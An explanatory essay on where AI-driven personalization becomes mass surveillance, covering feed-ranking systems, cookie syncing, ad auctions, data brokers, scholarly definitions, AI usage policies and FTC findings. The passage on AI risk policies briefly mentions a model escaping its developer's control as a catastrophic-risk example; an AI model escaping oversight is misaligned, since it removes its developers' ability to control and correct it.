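# Where commercial AI personalization ends and mass surveillance begins

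## How does a service turn behaviour into a profile?

Personalization means using data about a person to choose the content, prices, advertisements or answers they receive. Large online services mostly do this with a recommender system, software that ranks items for each user by predicted interest or response. To make these predictions, a company records what people do and then uses software to estimate their interests or traits from the record. European data protection law calls this estimation profiling. Companies present the result as relevant to the user. Critics, regulators and some courts have called part of this practice surveillance, meaning systematic attention to people's details or conduct for some purpose, but they disagree about what else a practice must involve to count as surveillance.

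The same log can serve personalization or surveillance, so the data alone can't show which is taking place. A video service can use a list of every video somebody opened last year, with the times, to decide what goes at the top of tomorrow's page. An investigator can use the same list to work out when that person sleeps, which illness worries them and perhaps how they vote. The use depends a good deal on what the company attaches to the list and who else gets a copy, so it helps to follow the data from the click onwards.

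### From a click to a ranked feed

A service builds a profile from events, each of which records one person's action on one item at one time. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn orders posts for its 1.2 billion members. For each member, the system keeps up to 1,000 of the most recent posts that appeared in the feed, drawn from a year of data, along with how the member responded to each one. The recorded responses include likes, comments, shares and "long dwell", which means staying on a post past a set time, so even a member who never presses a button produces data. The system also records ignored posts, though LinkedIn keeps only a random tenth of the posts that got no click.

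X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its main feed. The May 2026 version lists 15 actions that X's model predicts, including expanding a photo, opening someone's profile and blocking an author (X, 2026). In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the September 2025 release and found a model, off by default, that counts taking a screenshot as a sign of interest.

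An event is of little use until the service can link it to a user. If the user has logged in, the service can use the account number. Otherwise, it can use a cookie, a short text that a server leaves in the browser and reads at the next visit, or the advertising identifier that a phone's operating system assigns so that companies can recognize the device across apps. Some of these identifiers reveal more than others. A cookie on a site without logins is a random string, while a LinkedIn account usually carries a name and an employer, so any event linked to the account is also linked to a known person.

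All the data described so far is first-party data, meaning data that a service records about people's use of that service. It consists of rows that the company's staff can read, subject to any access rules the company sets.

The service next turns the rows into numbers. X's software encodes a user's history as an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates, and encodes every post the same way. Posts whose coordinates suit the user's become candidates for the feed. LinkedIn runs the whole sequence of posts and actions through a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Both companies have largely stopped describing users with traits that engineers pick by hand. LinkedIn dropped about 80 percent of its old input features, and X reports that it eliminated every hand-engineered one. As a result, the services may not store a tidy description of a person.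 The lasting record is the log, and the system computes the numbers from it when the user opens the app.

A ranking model then estimates, for each candidate, how likely the user is to take each action. LinkedIn typically scores 512 candidates per request. The X release that Bekavac and Mayer audited gathers some 1,700. The score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

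On X, likes and reposts have positive weights, and blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The company decides the size of the weights, and outsiders can't see it. Bekavac and Mayer found 30 weights in the 2025 code, all with a placeholder value of zero, but a document from 2023 gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like.

### A small example

Suppose a service describes each user and each post with three numbers, which stand for cooking, football and politics. A user who opens cooking posts, sometimes looks at football and scrolls past politics might have the vector (0.9, 0.2, −0.5). To measure how well a post suits the user, the software multiplies each of the user's numbers by the matching number for the post and adds the results, an operation called the dot product. For a bread recipe at (0.8, 0.1, 0.0), that gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 + (−0.5) × 0.0 = 0.74.

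The table adds two more posts, each with an invented chance of a like and of a reply. The final score weights a like at 1 and a reply at 27, as in the 2023 document.

| Post | Vector | Match | P(like) | P(reply) | Final score | Place in feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football highlights | (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.168 | 1 |
| Bread recipe | (0.8, 0.1, 0.0) | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.127 | 2 |
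| Election debate | (0.0, 0.2, 0.9) | −0.41 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.074 | 3 |

The bread recipe would come first if the service ranked items only by how well they match the user's profile. It comes second because people argue about football and the company has chosen to give replies a lot of weight. So the order reflects both the user's past behaviour and a business choice that the user never sees.

When the user watches the highlights, the service adds a row to the log, and the next vector moves slightly towards football, for example to (0.91, 0.29, −0.49). The match with the same highlights rises from 0.22 to 0.30. LinkedIn also updates the model itself every day on the newest interactions. In controlled tests against LinkedIn's previous ranker, Hertel and colleagues measured 2.1 percent more time spent and 3.5 percent more likes, comments and reshares. The gains were largest among the most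 active members, and new members showed no significant change, roughly as one would expect if the gains come mostly from using a member's long history.

Real embeddings are much harder to read than this one. Even the miniature model that X published for demonstration uses 256 numbers, and none of them is labelled "cooking" or "football". An older component of X's system sorts about 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities, and the released code doesn't describe what the members of any community have in common.

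### When an identifier joins the vector

A stranger who obtained a single line from this service, such as "user 48213, (0.9, 0.2, −0.5)", would learn almost nothing from it. The user number identifies an account only within the service, and the decimals can be interpreted only by comparing them with post vectors from the same model. The company can check which posts lie closest to the vector and look up the account.

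Suppose the service adds one field, the advertising identifier of the user's phone. A data broker, a company that collects and sells data about people it usually has no direct dealings with, may hold the same identifier alongside other facts. In its *Mobilewalla Complaint*, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleges that the broker Mobilewalla bought hashed email addresses, as well as plain-text phone numbers that suppliers had already paired with advertising identifiers. Hashing scrambles an address into a string of letters and numbers, but the same method always turns the same address into the same string, so two companies can match their records without showing each other the addresses. According to the complaint, Mobilewalla could also work out home addresses from where a device spent the evening.

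After the match, the line might hold a phone number, a street address, a visit to a clinic on Tuesday at 10:40, a liking for cooking and a distaste for politics. (A company would rather share a label such as "home cooks" than the raw vector, which is useless outside its own model.) The three numbers haven't changed and would still rank the bread recipe the same way. But where software previously started from an account and looked for posts, a person can now start from a phone number and look up where its owner went, or start from the clinic and list the devices that were there.

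### How other companies get the data

Most of the outside data comes from third-party tracking, which means recording a person's behaviour across sites or apps that other companies run. A web page usually loads pieces from many servers. One of those pieces may be a tracking pixel, a tiny image or scrap of code whose only purpose is to make the browser contact the tracker. The browser's request includes the address of the page and any cookie that the tracker left earlier.

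Seabra de Medeiros, Glatzl Junior and Lifschitz (2024) observed this in *Surveillance Capitalism Revealed* by routing a phone's traffic through a server that could read it. During one visit to samsung.com, the phone also contacted Facebook, TikTok, Pinterest, the advertising firm Criteo, an advertising exchange, and a company that specializes in linking several devices to one user. The request to Facebook contained the page address, the phone's model and screen size, and several Facebook cookies. When the researchers later opened the Brazilian news site globo.com, they found Samsung advertisements throughout it. Because they tested only one phone and one visit, they can't rule out that globo.com was showing everyone those advertisements that week, but the captured requests are direct evidence of which companies received which data.

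Browsers let only the server that set a cookie read it, so two trackers know the same browser by two different strings. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law*, first published in 2022, explain how the industry gets round this restriction with cookie syncing. The first tracker makes the browser call the second tracker's server and puts its own identifier in the web address. The second tracker reads that identifier along with its own cookie, and from then on the two companies can merge their files directly, in an exchange that can't be observed from the user's browser. They cite a 2018 estimate that 53 firms observed more than 91 percent of users' browsing. Deleting cookies gives limited protection, because trackers can also recognize a browser by its fingerprint, the particular combination of software version, settings and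 hardware, and then restore the deleted cookie.

A tracker in an app is part of the app's code and can read the phone's identifiers. Users generally can't tell which companies the app is contacting.

### What an advertising auction gives away

Real-time bidding, the automated auction that fills an advertising slot while the page loads, spreads data even more widely. A supply-side platform, acting for the website or app, offers the slot to an exchange, which runs the auction. The exchange sends a bid request to demand-side platforms, which bid for advertisers. According to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, a bid request can contain the page's address and topic, the make of the device, several identifiers, the user's year of birth, gender and interests, and a location as exact as latitude and longitude.

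The bidder who knows the most about a user can best judge what the ad slot is worth, so bidders pass bid requests on to data management platforms. These platforms try to recognize the user and add data that advertisers have uploaded or brokers have sold.

Every bidder sees the request, although only one wins the slot. FTC staff wrote on the agency's technology blog that each auction may send data to dozens of bidders, and cited experts who see few if any technical controls on what the losers keep. *PriveShield* (2025), a research project on isolating browser profiles, describes bidders as gaining access to a user's cookies only after they win. Both accounts can be right, because the request already carries identifiers that a bidder may recognize from earlier syncs, even though the cookie stays in the browser until someone wins the right to sync with it.

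The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL, 2022) estimated that the industry broadcast the average American's online activity and location 747 times a day, and the average European's 376 times. It also counted 4,698 companies that Google allowed to receive such data about people in the US. ICCL campaigns against the practice and has taken parts of the industry to court, and its figures are now four years old.

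Google disputes this. In AdExchanger's *A Programmatic Kill Switch*, the company says that its bid requests contain no personally identifiable information, no sensitive details such as health or political views, and no precise location. Yet in March 2026 a federal judge in California approved a settlement under which Google must offer users a switch that limits what the requests contain. According to PPC Land's *Judge approves Google RTB settlement forcing new user privacy control* (2026), the switch removes Google's own encrypted number for the user, the phone's advertising identifier, the IP address, and the data that lets bidders match cookies. Users have to turn the switch on themselves, and until they do, the requests probably contain all four. Much of the disagreement is over whether a string that singles out one phone identifies a person. The FTC pointed out that some brokers advertise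 a service that matches such strings to names and home addresses, so Google's distinction offers limited reassurance.

### A profile for a model and a profile for a person

*From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the ordinary platform profile an "optimization artifact". The profile exists to improve matching and retention, and it is stored in embeddings and model parameters that neither the user nor anyone else can easily read. AI assistants that keep notes on their users in plain sentences are an exception. An embedding can still harm users, for instance by steering them towards material that is bad for them, but it is poorly suited to finding out where a named person was on a given day.

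The FTC alleges that a client once gave the data broker Mobilewalla a list of advertising identifiers for "devices of interest". Mobilewalla returned thousands of coordinates with times, IP addresses, and the names of the apps that had supplied each location, including the gay dating app Grindr. Another client proposed drawing a boundary around the homes of people relevant to a private lawsuit and tracing their movements over the previous two years. Neither request involved ranking anything. Mobilewalla estimated that about 60 percent of its data between 2018 and mid-2020 came from advertising auctions, including ones it had lost. The exchanges' terms prohibited keeping that data or using it for anything except advertising.

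A recommender system can hold both the unreadable kind of profile and the searchable kind that brokers keep. The X code that Bekavac and Mayer audited can label posts as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label has no effect on recommendations, and they found nothing in the release to contradict this. The same code can log how many posts of each leaning it served, together with the viewer's user ID. The logging is off by default, and they could not establish whether X turns it on. If it does, X has a readable count of the left, right and neutral posts each user was shown, which the ranking doesn't need. LinkedIn doesn't need an extra label to have a readable profile, because it already stores each member's history so that its servers can fetch it when the member opens the feed. An employee with permission and a query tool could look up a named member's history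 without any new data.

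## What is mass surveillance, and must a government carry it out?

A LinkedIn employee who kept looking up one member's reading history would be carrying out surveillance by almost any definition. Whether LinkedIn is carrying out surveillance when only software processes that history is less clear. Scholars, campaigners and regulators define surveillance differently, and they also disagree about whether a company can carry out mass surveillance.

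### How scholars define surveillance

English took the word "surveillance" from French in the nineteenth century, and people mostly used it for a close watch on suspected spies and criminals. It can now describe a whole economy, as when Shoshana Zuboff uses "surveillance capitalism" to name one that turns recorded behaviour into predictions for sale. In *Surveillance*, the sociologist David Lyon (2022) covers this whole range by defining surveillance as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" in order to influence, manage, protect or direct people.

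The definition doesn't mention governments, secrecy or harm. Lyon notes that American legal usage is narrower and ties surveillance to gathering evidence, while EU usage includes targeted advertising. Lyon also allows for surveillance in which no operator deliberately pays attention to a particular person, because software can assemble a profile from scattered data. A ranked feed qualifies fairly easily because the system continuously processes personal details to influence what people watch.

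Lyon calls surveillance an "umbrella concept" that covers more specific practices such as tracking and profiling. It also covers health officials following an outbreak, and Lyon accepts that surveillance can protect people, so calling something surveillance in this sense isn't yet a criticism. A 2006 report for the UK Information Commissioner, which the British online privacy research centre REPHRAIN quotes, used almost the same words but included "control" and "entitlement" among the purposes. A welfare office checking who may claim a benefit is an example of surveillance for entitlement.

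Roger Clarke, an Australian information systems researcher, coined the word "dataveillance" in 1986 for watching people through their data. Clarke (2021) explains that he meant the word to draw attention to a change in costs. Watching data was far cheaper than watching people directly and nearly as informative, so an organization could afford to watch many more people.

Clarke (1997), in *Introduction to Dataveillance and Information Privacy, and Definitions of Terms*, separates personal from mass surveillance. Personal surveillance targets "an identified person", usually for a specific reason. Mass surveillance targets groups, usually large ones, generally "to identify individuals who belong to some particular class of interest" to the watcher. Dataveillance, which works through "the systematic use of personal data systems", divides the same way. A detective who pulls one suspect's bank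 statements is carrying out personal dataveillance, while a tax office that compares every bank account in the country with every tax return to find people who left something out is carrying out mass dataveillance.

Clarke (2011) wrote in *Mass Surveillance*, a briefing for the Australian Privacy Foundation, that organizations conducting mass surveillance mostly pick out individuals "as a means of creating suspicion", which then justifies personal surveillance of them. Ordinary policing starts with a suspicion, which leads to a search.

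This purpose matters for recommender systems because a feed starts with a person and looks for items, whereas mass surveillance, as Clarke describes it, starts with a class and looks for the people in it. (Advertisers often do look for people, such as when a retailer wants to reach users who seem to be pregnant.) But Clarke only says that the purpose holds "in general", and the one-sentence definition from 2021 omits it. Under that definition, monitoring one person is personal surveillance and monitoring several is mass surveillance, so any shop that systematically logs its customers would be carrying out mass surveillance. Clarke may not object to this result, since the same paper describes the big platforms' business model as a "digital surveillance economy".

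*The concepts of surveillance and sousveillance* (Thomsen, 2019) collects several definitions of surveillance used by the philosopher Kevin Macnish. The shortest, from his book *The Ethics of Surveillance*, is "the sustained monitoring of a person or people". His definition in an earlier article also specifies that the person is a competent adult and has not consented. His encyclopaedia entry defines the watcher as attending to somebody in particular, for a particular reason. Macnish offered the book's and the article's versions only as working definitions, but the additions greatly change what counts as surveillance. If lack of consent is part of the meaning, a feed whose users freely agreed to it isn't surveillance, however much it records. If the watcher needs a particular target, bulk collection hardly counts until someone picks a name out of it. None of the definitions mentions the state.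 According to O'Hara's review of the book, some of its eleven applied contexts concern governments and the rest mostly assume a private watcher, such as a journalist or a carer.

Thomsen tries to turn these working definitions into a test. An observer surveils a person if it observes them extensively enough, intends to learn something about them, and uses a method that could succeed. Gazing into a crystal ball is not surveillance, because the method could not succeed. The observer can be an institution or an algorithm, and observation can meet the test whether or not it is wrong.

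Two of Thomsen's exclusions have odd results for online services. Thomsen doesn't count information that the target communicates to the observer, since otherwise every interview would be surveillance. On a strict reading, a video service that times how long somebody watches is observing them, while an assistant that remembers what they typed to it is only taking part in a conversation, even though the typed words probably reveal more. Thomsen also requires the observation to come fairly soon after the event, which excludes a historian reading Bismarck's letters but not a spy reading the current chancellor's. An investigator who buys a two-year-old location history falls somewhere in between.

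Macnish (2020), in *Mass Surveillance*, argues that somebody loses privacy only when another party who can understand private information gets access to it. Automated systems don't understand what they process, on this view, so automated mass surveillance causes no significant loss of privacy by itself. Macnish still calls it mass surveillance, and "deeply problematic" for other reasons. The argument could give a company some reassurance about a ranking model that handles unlabelled numbers, but less about an assistant that can summarize a year of somebody's messages, because many more people would dispute that such a system understands nothing. In both cases the company also keeps a log that a person could later read.

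### Suspicion, and who is watching

Rights groups define mass surveillance mainly by the lack of a reason to watch each person. *Mass surveillance*, an explainer from Privacy International, a London charity that has challenged bulk interception in court, calls it "indiscriminate surveillance". The watcher gathers, analyses or generates data on "indefinite or large numbers of people" rather than only on individuals reasonably suspected of wrongdoing. That definition could cover a company, but every watcher the explainer goes on to mention is a government, an intelligence agency or a police force. It describes company records as "private troves of data available for states to exploit".

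Issues Online's *Issues 317 Privacy* defines mass surveillance more broadly, as "any system" that gathers data on individuals without trying to limit the dataset to "well-defined targeted individuals". That wording covers both LinkedIn's feed and a supermarket loyalty card.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its member states adopted in November 2021, does not define mass surveillance. Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* quotes it as saying that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". That sentence doesn't limit the ban to governments, but without a definition it is unclear whether the ban covers an advertising network. South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* reports that Gabriela Ramos, UNESCO's lead spokeswoman for the text, justified the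 ban by calling such technologies invasive and contrary to human rights, without naming any country or enterprise.

UNESCO may have needed the vagueness to get agreement. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) notes that states apply the text voluntarily and that some of the 193 members are known to use AI for this kind of surveillance.

Amnesty International's *Surveillance Giants* (2019) accuses Google and Facebook of "indiscriminate corporate surveillance", meaning that they collect data on billions of people, infer their moods, politics and vulnerabilities, and sell advertisers the chance to reach them. Amnesty notes that the companies don't sell the personal data itself. It mostly uses "mass surveillance" for states and "ubiquitous" or "corporate" surveillance for the companies, but it applies the same test, which is whether people are watched without any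 individual reason.

The broadest definition comes from the FTC, which asked the public in August 2022 whether it should write new rules on "commercial surveillance". It defined the term as the "collection, aggregation, analysis, retention, transfer, or monetization of consumer data" and of anything derived directly from that data. This covers even a bakery that keeps its customers' email addresses. Such a broad definition was useful to the FTC because it was opening an inquiry into which practices do harm, but it would be far too broad for a ban.

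The table compares the definitions on six points.

| Definition | Who watches | How many people | Suspicion | Purpose | Must the watcher identify people? | Necessary consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon: surveillance | Anyone | Any number | Not mentioned | Influence, management, protection or direction | No | None |
| Clarke: mass surveillance | Any organization | Groups, usually large | Often created by the watching | Usually to find members of a class, sometimes to deter | Usually the aim | None |
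| Macnish's book: surveillance | Anyone | One or more | Not mentioned | Any | Not stated | None |
| Privacy International: mass surveillance | Governments, in all its examples | Large or indefinite numbers | Absent | Any | No | Interference with privacy |
| Amnesty International: corporate surveillance | Google and Facebook | Billions | Absent | Advertising revenue | No | Interference with privacy |
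| FTC: commercial surveillance | Companies | Any number | Not mentioned | Any | Not stated | None |

Lyon's view has the most practical effect on the question of identification. Lyon's 2001 definition covered personal data "whether identifiable or not", and the 2022 article argues that surveillance now often reaches far beyond identifiable individuals. Replacing names with random strings therefore doesn't take a company outside Lyon's definition. The company might fall outside Clarke's if it had no way of linking the string back to the person, but that is difficult to promise when there is a trade in matching advertising identifiers to home addresses.

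### Can a company carry out mass surveillance?

People who reserve the term for governments usually do so because a state can arrest people, tax them or turn them back at a border, and because hardly anyone can give up their citizenship to avoid being watched. Facebook also relied on the difference in choice when it replied to Amnesty. It said that it "strongly disagrees" with the label "surveillance-based" because people choose to use its products, unlike the involuntary government surveillance that the right to privacy is about.

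Many of Privacy International's objections also apply only to states. It objects that bulk powers let the executive watch people without independent approval in each case, and that they treat everyone as guilty until proven innocent. An advertising network has no judicial approval to bypass and doesn't treat its audience as suspects. In 2011, Clarke listed East Germany under the Stasi, China, Burma and North Korea as heavy users of mass surveillance. Using the term for personalized playlists too would probably weaken it somewhat as a warning about the Stasi, and it isn't clear that this would improve understanding of playlists.

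Amnesty's answer to Facebook is that leaving is not a realistic choice. In 2019 Google handled over 90 percent of internet searches, and Facebook's main platform had 2.45 billion monthly users. Facebook also collected data about people who had never joined. In 2018 it told a committee of the British Parliament that its "Like" button appeared on 8.4 million websites and its tracking pixel on 2.2 million, and its data policy stated that it received information about visitors with or without an account. Facebook replied that it didn't build profiles on non-users and, apart from security and fraud prevention, no longer stored data from buttons like these with user or device identifiers. Even if that is right, people can't leave a service they never joined, so the argument from choice is weakest for them. It is strongest for a service whose users can see what it records and could easily replace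 it.

Amnesty also appeals to human rights law. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that states must protect privacy against interference, whether it comes from "State authorities or from natural or legal persons". A company is a legal person, so it can violate privacy, but this doesn't establish that the violation is mass surveillance. On that point, Amnesty extends a finding about states to Google and Facebook. UN human rights bodies have found that indiscriminate mass surveillance is never permissible, because nobody can weigh necessity and proportionality for each individual.

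This step needs more support. A state has to justify intruding on people who never agreed to it, whereas a company normally says its users agreed. Amnesty's conclusion therefore depends on its further claim that users didn't agree freely, because Google and Facebook made tracking for advertising a condition of using their services. That claim was plausible for both companies in 2019. But if a company offered an equally good version without the tracking, most of the argument would no longer apply to its users, though it would still apply to people the company tracks on other sites without asking them.

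Another argument for the broad view is that companies supply states with data. Amnesty describes Sensorvault, a Google database that in 2019 held detailed location records from at least hundreds of millions of devices, going back nearly a decade. Amnesty argues that the two companies extracted data on a scale that people would never have tolerated from a government, and that governments then had a reason not to regulate them, because they wanted access to the data. It acknowledges that both companies have resisted government demands for information about users. A company that supplies a state isn't doing the searching itself, but it decided what to record about everybody and how long to keep it, and without those decisions the state would have had nothing to search.

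The power to arrest is probably better understood as a reason state surveillance is especially dangerous than as part of the definition of surveillance. Suppose a private detective and a police officer run the same photograph through the same face search engine. It would be strange to say that only the officer was surveilling anyone. Lyon, Clarke and Macnish all leave the state out of their definitions. In 2021, the CCLA, a Canadian civil liberties group, reported that Canadian regulators had applied the phrase "mass surveillance" to Clearview AI, a private face search company.

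The suspicion test works less well for companies. Police need reasonable suspicion before they intrude on someone, but a shop doesn't need it to keep a record of its sales, and people don't generally expect it to. If the test applied to companies, every large customer database would fail it, a bookshop's as well as a location broker's. Anyone who claims that companies carry out mass surveillance therefore needs a different test. It could be based on consent, or on whether the company can look up what a named person did.

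### How AI risk policies treat surveillance

An AI risk policy is a law, official framework or company policy that lists harms from AI and sets limits on them. The best-known public policies mostly leave out surveillance, and so avoid these difficulties.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage, for example because a model helped someone build a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control. A government could use AI to watch an entire population for twenty years without causing such an incident. This surveillance falls outside the definition because of how the law measures harm, so its omission does not imply that it is acceptable.

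The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It requires signatories with the most capable models to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Surveillance isn't on that list, but these signatories must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Each developer decides whether to include mass surveillance among them, and the code has no test for separating surveillance from personalization.

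The International AI Safety Report 2026 assesses evidence but sets no rules. It was written by an international panel of experts led by Yoshua Bengio. Its risk chapters cover subjects such as crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, jobs and human autonomy. None focuses mainly on surveillance, although the 2025 edition had a section on privacy.

Companies' usage policies, which tell customers what they may do with a model, are more specific. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* names surveillance in the heading of one of its prohibitions. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API usage policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. Customers may not use Anthropic's models to "target or track a person" without consent by monitoring their location, movements, online activities, communications or associations.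 The ban also covers the analysis of data collected earlier, including data the customer bought. It applies to every user, so it binds a marketing firm as much as a police force. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) described its revised wording on surveillance, tracking and profiling as a clearer statement of existing limits, so the stance is older than the current version.

Anthropic's policy exempts aggregated or anonymized analysis and tracking that people have agreed to, such as in consumer apps "where a user has opted in". Ordinary personalization is therefore allowed if the user opted in, but many feeds start learning from behaviour as soon as somebody opens an account. Anthropic doesn't say whether accepting the terms of service counts as agreement. If acceptance doesn't count, a developer who used Claude, Anthropic's model, to rank such a feed would break the literal rule against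 monitoring online activities without consent. Anthropic probably doesn't intend this, since it also says the policy doesn't rule out any industry or line of business as such.

The rule on data brokers has a different kind of gap. It bars customers from combining personal data from several sources into profiles for sale without people's awareness and agreement, but only when they do so "in furtherance of use prohibited under this Usage Policy". The rule would cover a broker that sells location histories to people who track others, but it might not cover one that sells lists of likely sofa buyers.

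The words "mass surveillance" don't appear in the policy, but they do appear in its companion guidance for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. As of July 2026, Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* prohibited "mass surveillance across multiple websites or platforms" in order to send communications or take other targeted action. That sounds much more like marketing than government policing, so Anthropic evidently thinks private customers are capable of mass surveillance. The guidance doesn't define the phrase, but a service that watches only its own users falls outside this particular ban because the ban specifies "multiple websites or platforms".

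Anthropic may sign contracts with certain government customers that adjust its restrictions to their mission and legal authority, if it judges the safeguards adequate. People who define mass surveillance as something only states do worry most about government customers, and some governments can negotiate their terms. This helps explain why people have argued so closely over the wording of AI companies' Pentagon contracts.

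OpenAI and Google describe the conduct they prohibit rather than relying on the word "surveillance". OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid customers to monitor or profile people through their private or sensitive information without authorization, or to build face recognition databases without consent. They also forbid classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, and give profiling as an example. Read literally, that would prohibit much ordinary advertising. Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent. Neither company limits these rules to governments or exempts recommender systems by name, so whether personalization is allowed depends mostly on consent. Google's separate AI Principles used to rule out surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms, but the company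 dropped that pledge in February 2025.

All three usage policies leave the same gap because they bind the people who use a company's models. When an AI company profiles the users of its own assistant, its privacy policy governs the profiling, and the surveillance ban it imposes on customers doesn't automatically apply.

### Six test cases

Six cases make it easier to see how much depends on the choice of definition.

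- **A.** A video service ranks each person's feed using only what that person does on the service.
- **B.** An advertising network follows people across sites that other companies run.
- **C.** An AI assistant chooses advertisements for a user from what it remembers of their chats.
- **D.** A data broker sells the location histories of phones.
- **E.** A face search engine lets customers look up people who have never used it.
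- **F.** A government agency buys the broker's location histories and searches them with AI.

In the table, the state-only definition is Privacy International's test limited to surveillance by governments, and the broad definition is Lyon's. In the last column, surveillance must aim to find the people who belong to some class, which Clarke describes as its usual purpose but not as a requirement.

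| Case | State-only | Broad | Does someone use the data to find people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Video feed | No | Yes | Not for ranking |
| B. Advertising network | No | Yes | Yes, when it selects an audience |
| C. Assistant with advertisements | No | Yes | Only if advertisers can choose types of user |
| D. Location broker | No | Yes | Its customers can |
| E. Face search engine | No | Yes | Yes, though usually one person at a time |
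| F. Agency with the broker's data | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the state-only definition, only F counts as mass surveillance. The location histories become mass surveillance when the agency receives them, even though the phones' owners have done nothing new and the broker may have been selling the same records to private customers for years. The definition would never apply to a private customer like Mobilewalla's client with the lawsuit, however many people it tracked.

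Lyon's definition covers all six, so it gives no reason to worry more about the agency than about the video feed. The FTC's would cover A to E and the broker's side of the sale in F. A ban on everything that either definition covers would include recommender systems and most online shops.

Only the column for Clarke's purpose separates the video feed from the location broker, but applying it requires knowing what people do with the data after collecting it. If the video service let an employee list everyone who had watched films about abortion, A would join F's group even if the feed that users see stayed the same.

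In F, the agency might run only one search, for one suspect, with a warrant. It would then have a reason for that search, but not for holding the histories of everyone else in the file. Privacy International's definition of mass surveillance covers acquiring and storing data as well as analysing it, so the purchase would meet that definition even if the agency never looked at more than one phone.

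## What have regulators found in commercial profiling?

Applying any of these definitions to a company requires facts that the company usually keeps private, such as how long it holds a log and who else gets a copy. Researchers can read released code or intercept one phone's traffic, but a regulator can order a company to answer questions. The fullest answers so far come from an FTC inquiry that began in December 2020, when the agency sent identical orders to nine companies: Amazon (as the owner of Twitch, a live video service), ByteDance (for TikTok), Discord, Facebook, Reddit, Snap, Twitter, WhatsApp and YouTube. The FTC staff report *A Look Behind the Screens* (2024) gives the results.

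### What the companies had to answer

The FTC used its Section 6(b) power, which lets it demand written answers for a study even when it doesn't suspect a company of breaking the law. It asked what each company collected about people, where the data came from, how long the company kept it and who else received it. It also asked how the company applied algorithms to personal information, whether it predicted traits such as age, and whether it gave Americans the privacy rights that Europeans have. The FTC stopped at nine companies because a federal paperwork law would have required a slower approval process for ten.

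The answers cover 2019 and 2020, so the information is now about six years old. Because the law forbids the FTC to reveal trade secrets, staff wrote "most Companies" or "at least one Company" instead of giving names. A reader can't tell whether the worst practices were common across the industry or mostly limited to one firm.

In the preface, Samuel Levine, who then ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, complains that some companies gave incomplete and self-serving responses. The orders told each company to name everyone with whom it shared personal information, but none produced a complete list. Some said it was impossible, and staff suspected that these companies were either unable or unwilling to account for their own sharing. Those two problems are hard to tell apart from outside a company.

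### What they collected, and about whom

The services recorded between 5 and 135 measures of each user's activity, with an average of 28. Most companies counted the messages a user sent or received. The number of traits and categories that a company attached to its users was as low as zero, but some companies sent the FTC spreadsheets with thousands of entries, and some couldn't state a total. In general, only companies that relied on their own data, without taking in data from elsewhere, could list what they held.

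Most of the companies that sold advertising bought outside data, such as household income, location and interests, from brokers and others, and all of the buyers used it to target advertisements. Advertisers also uploaded lists of their customers, and tracking pixels on advertisers' sites sent the companies data on what visitors did there.

The same channels brought in data about people who had no account. Uploaded address books include friends who never joined, and a shop's customer list includes people who don't use Snapchat. Most companies said that they didn't collect or infer demographic traits for non-users, but at least one did infer them. This gives some support to Facebook's earlier claim that it didn't build profiles on non-users, at least as a description of common practice, though companies still received the raw data. Only a few companies had a process for non-users to request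 deletion.

Most of the companies also used software to infer things that people hadn't told them, most often age, gender and interests. Some also inferred education, marital status, home ownership, household income percentile, or whether someone had toddlers or teenagers. Very few collected or inferred race or ethnicity. Interest categories could reveal as much as demographic ones. For example, placing a user in a "divorce support" category suggests their marital status. Staff pointed out that inference undermines users' choice about what to share, because a company can fill in a marital status that the user left blank.

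### Retention, deletion and control

All nine companies said they had practices to limit how long they kept data. Most claimed to have written policies, but only about half of those could produce one that dealt specifically with retention and deletion. A common rule was to keep data for as long as the company had a business purpose for it, with no set end date. Most companies didn't delete abandoned accounts on their own initiative.

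When a user asked for deletion, most companies first waited, usually 14 to 90 days, in case the user came back. Some then removed the identifying details and kept the rest. Staff objected that users expect deletion to mean erasure, and that other parties can sometimes work out whose data it was. Even the companies that did erase data made exceptions, such as for posts a user had made public.

Users had little say over what the algorithms did with their data. Only one company claimed to offer a way to opt out of all such analysis. The other companies' choices mostly concerned advertising, and at least one company kept using inferred traits to target advertisements after a user had opted out. Another said that opting out removed the user's whole history, including inferences, so a thorough opt-out was evidently possible. One service showed posts in chronological order instead of ranking them.

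Most of the companies shared personal information with outsiders, most often service providers, app developers and law enforcement. No company described auditing the recipients to check that they followed the terms.

### Why staff wrote "vast surveillance"

The phrase appears in the executive summary, just after staff write that some firms have constant access, across several devices, to people's relationships, religious faiths, medical conditions and "every other facet of our behavior". They call this access "vast surveillance" and say it has harmed privacy, competition and well-being.

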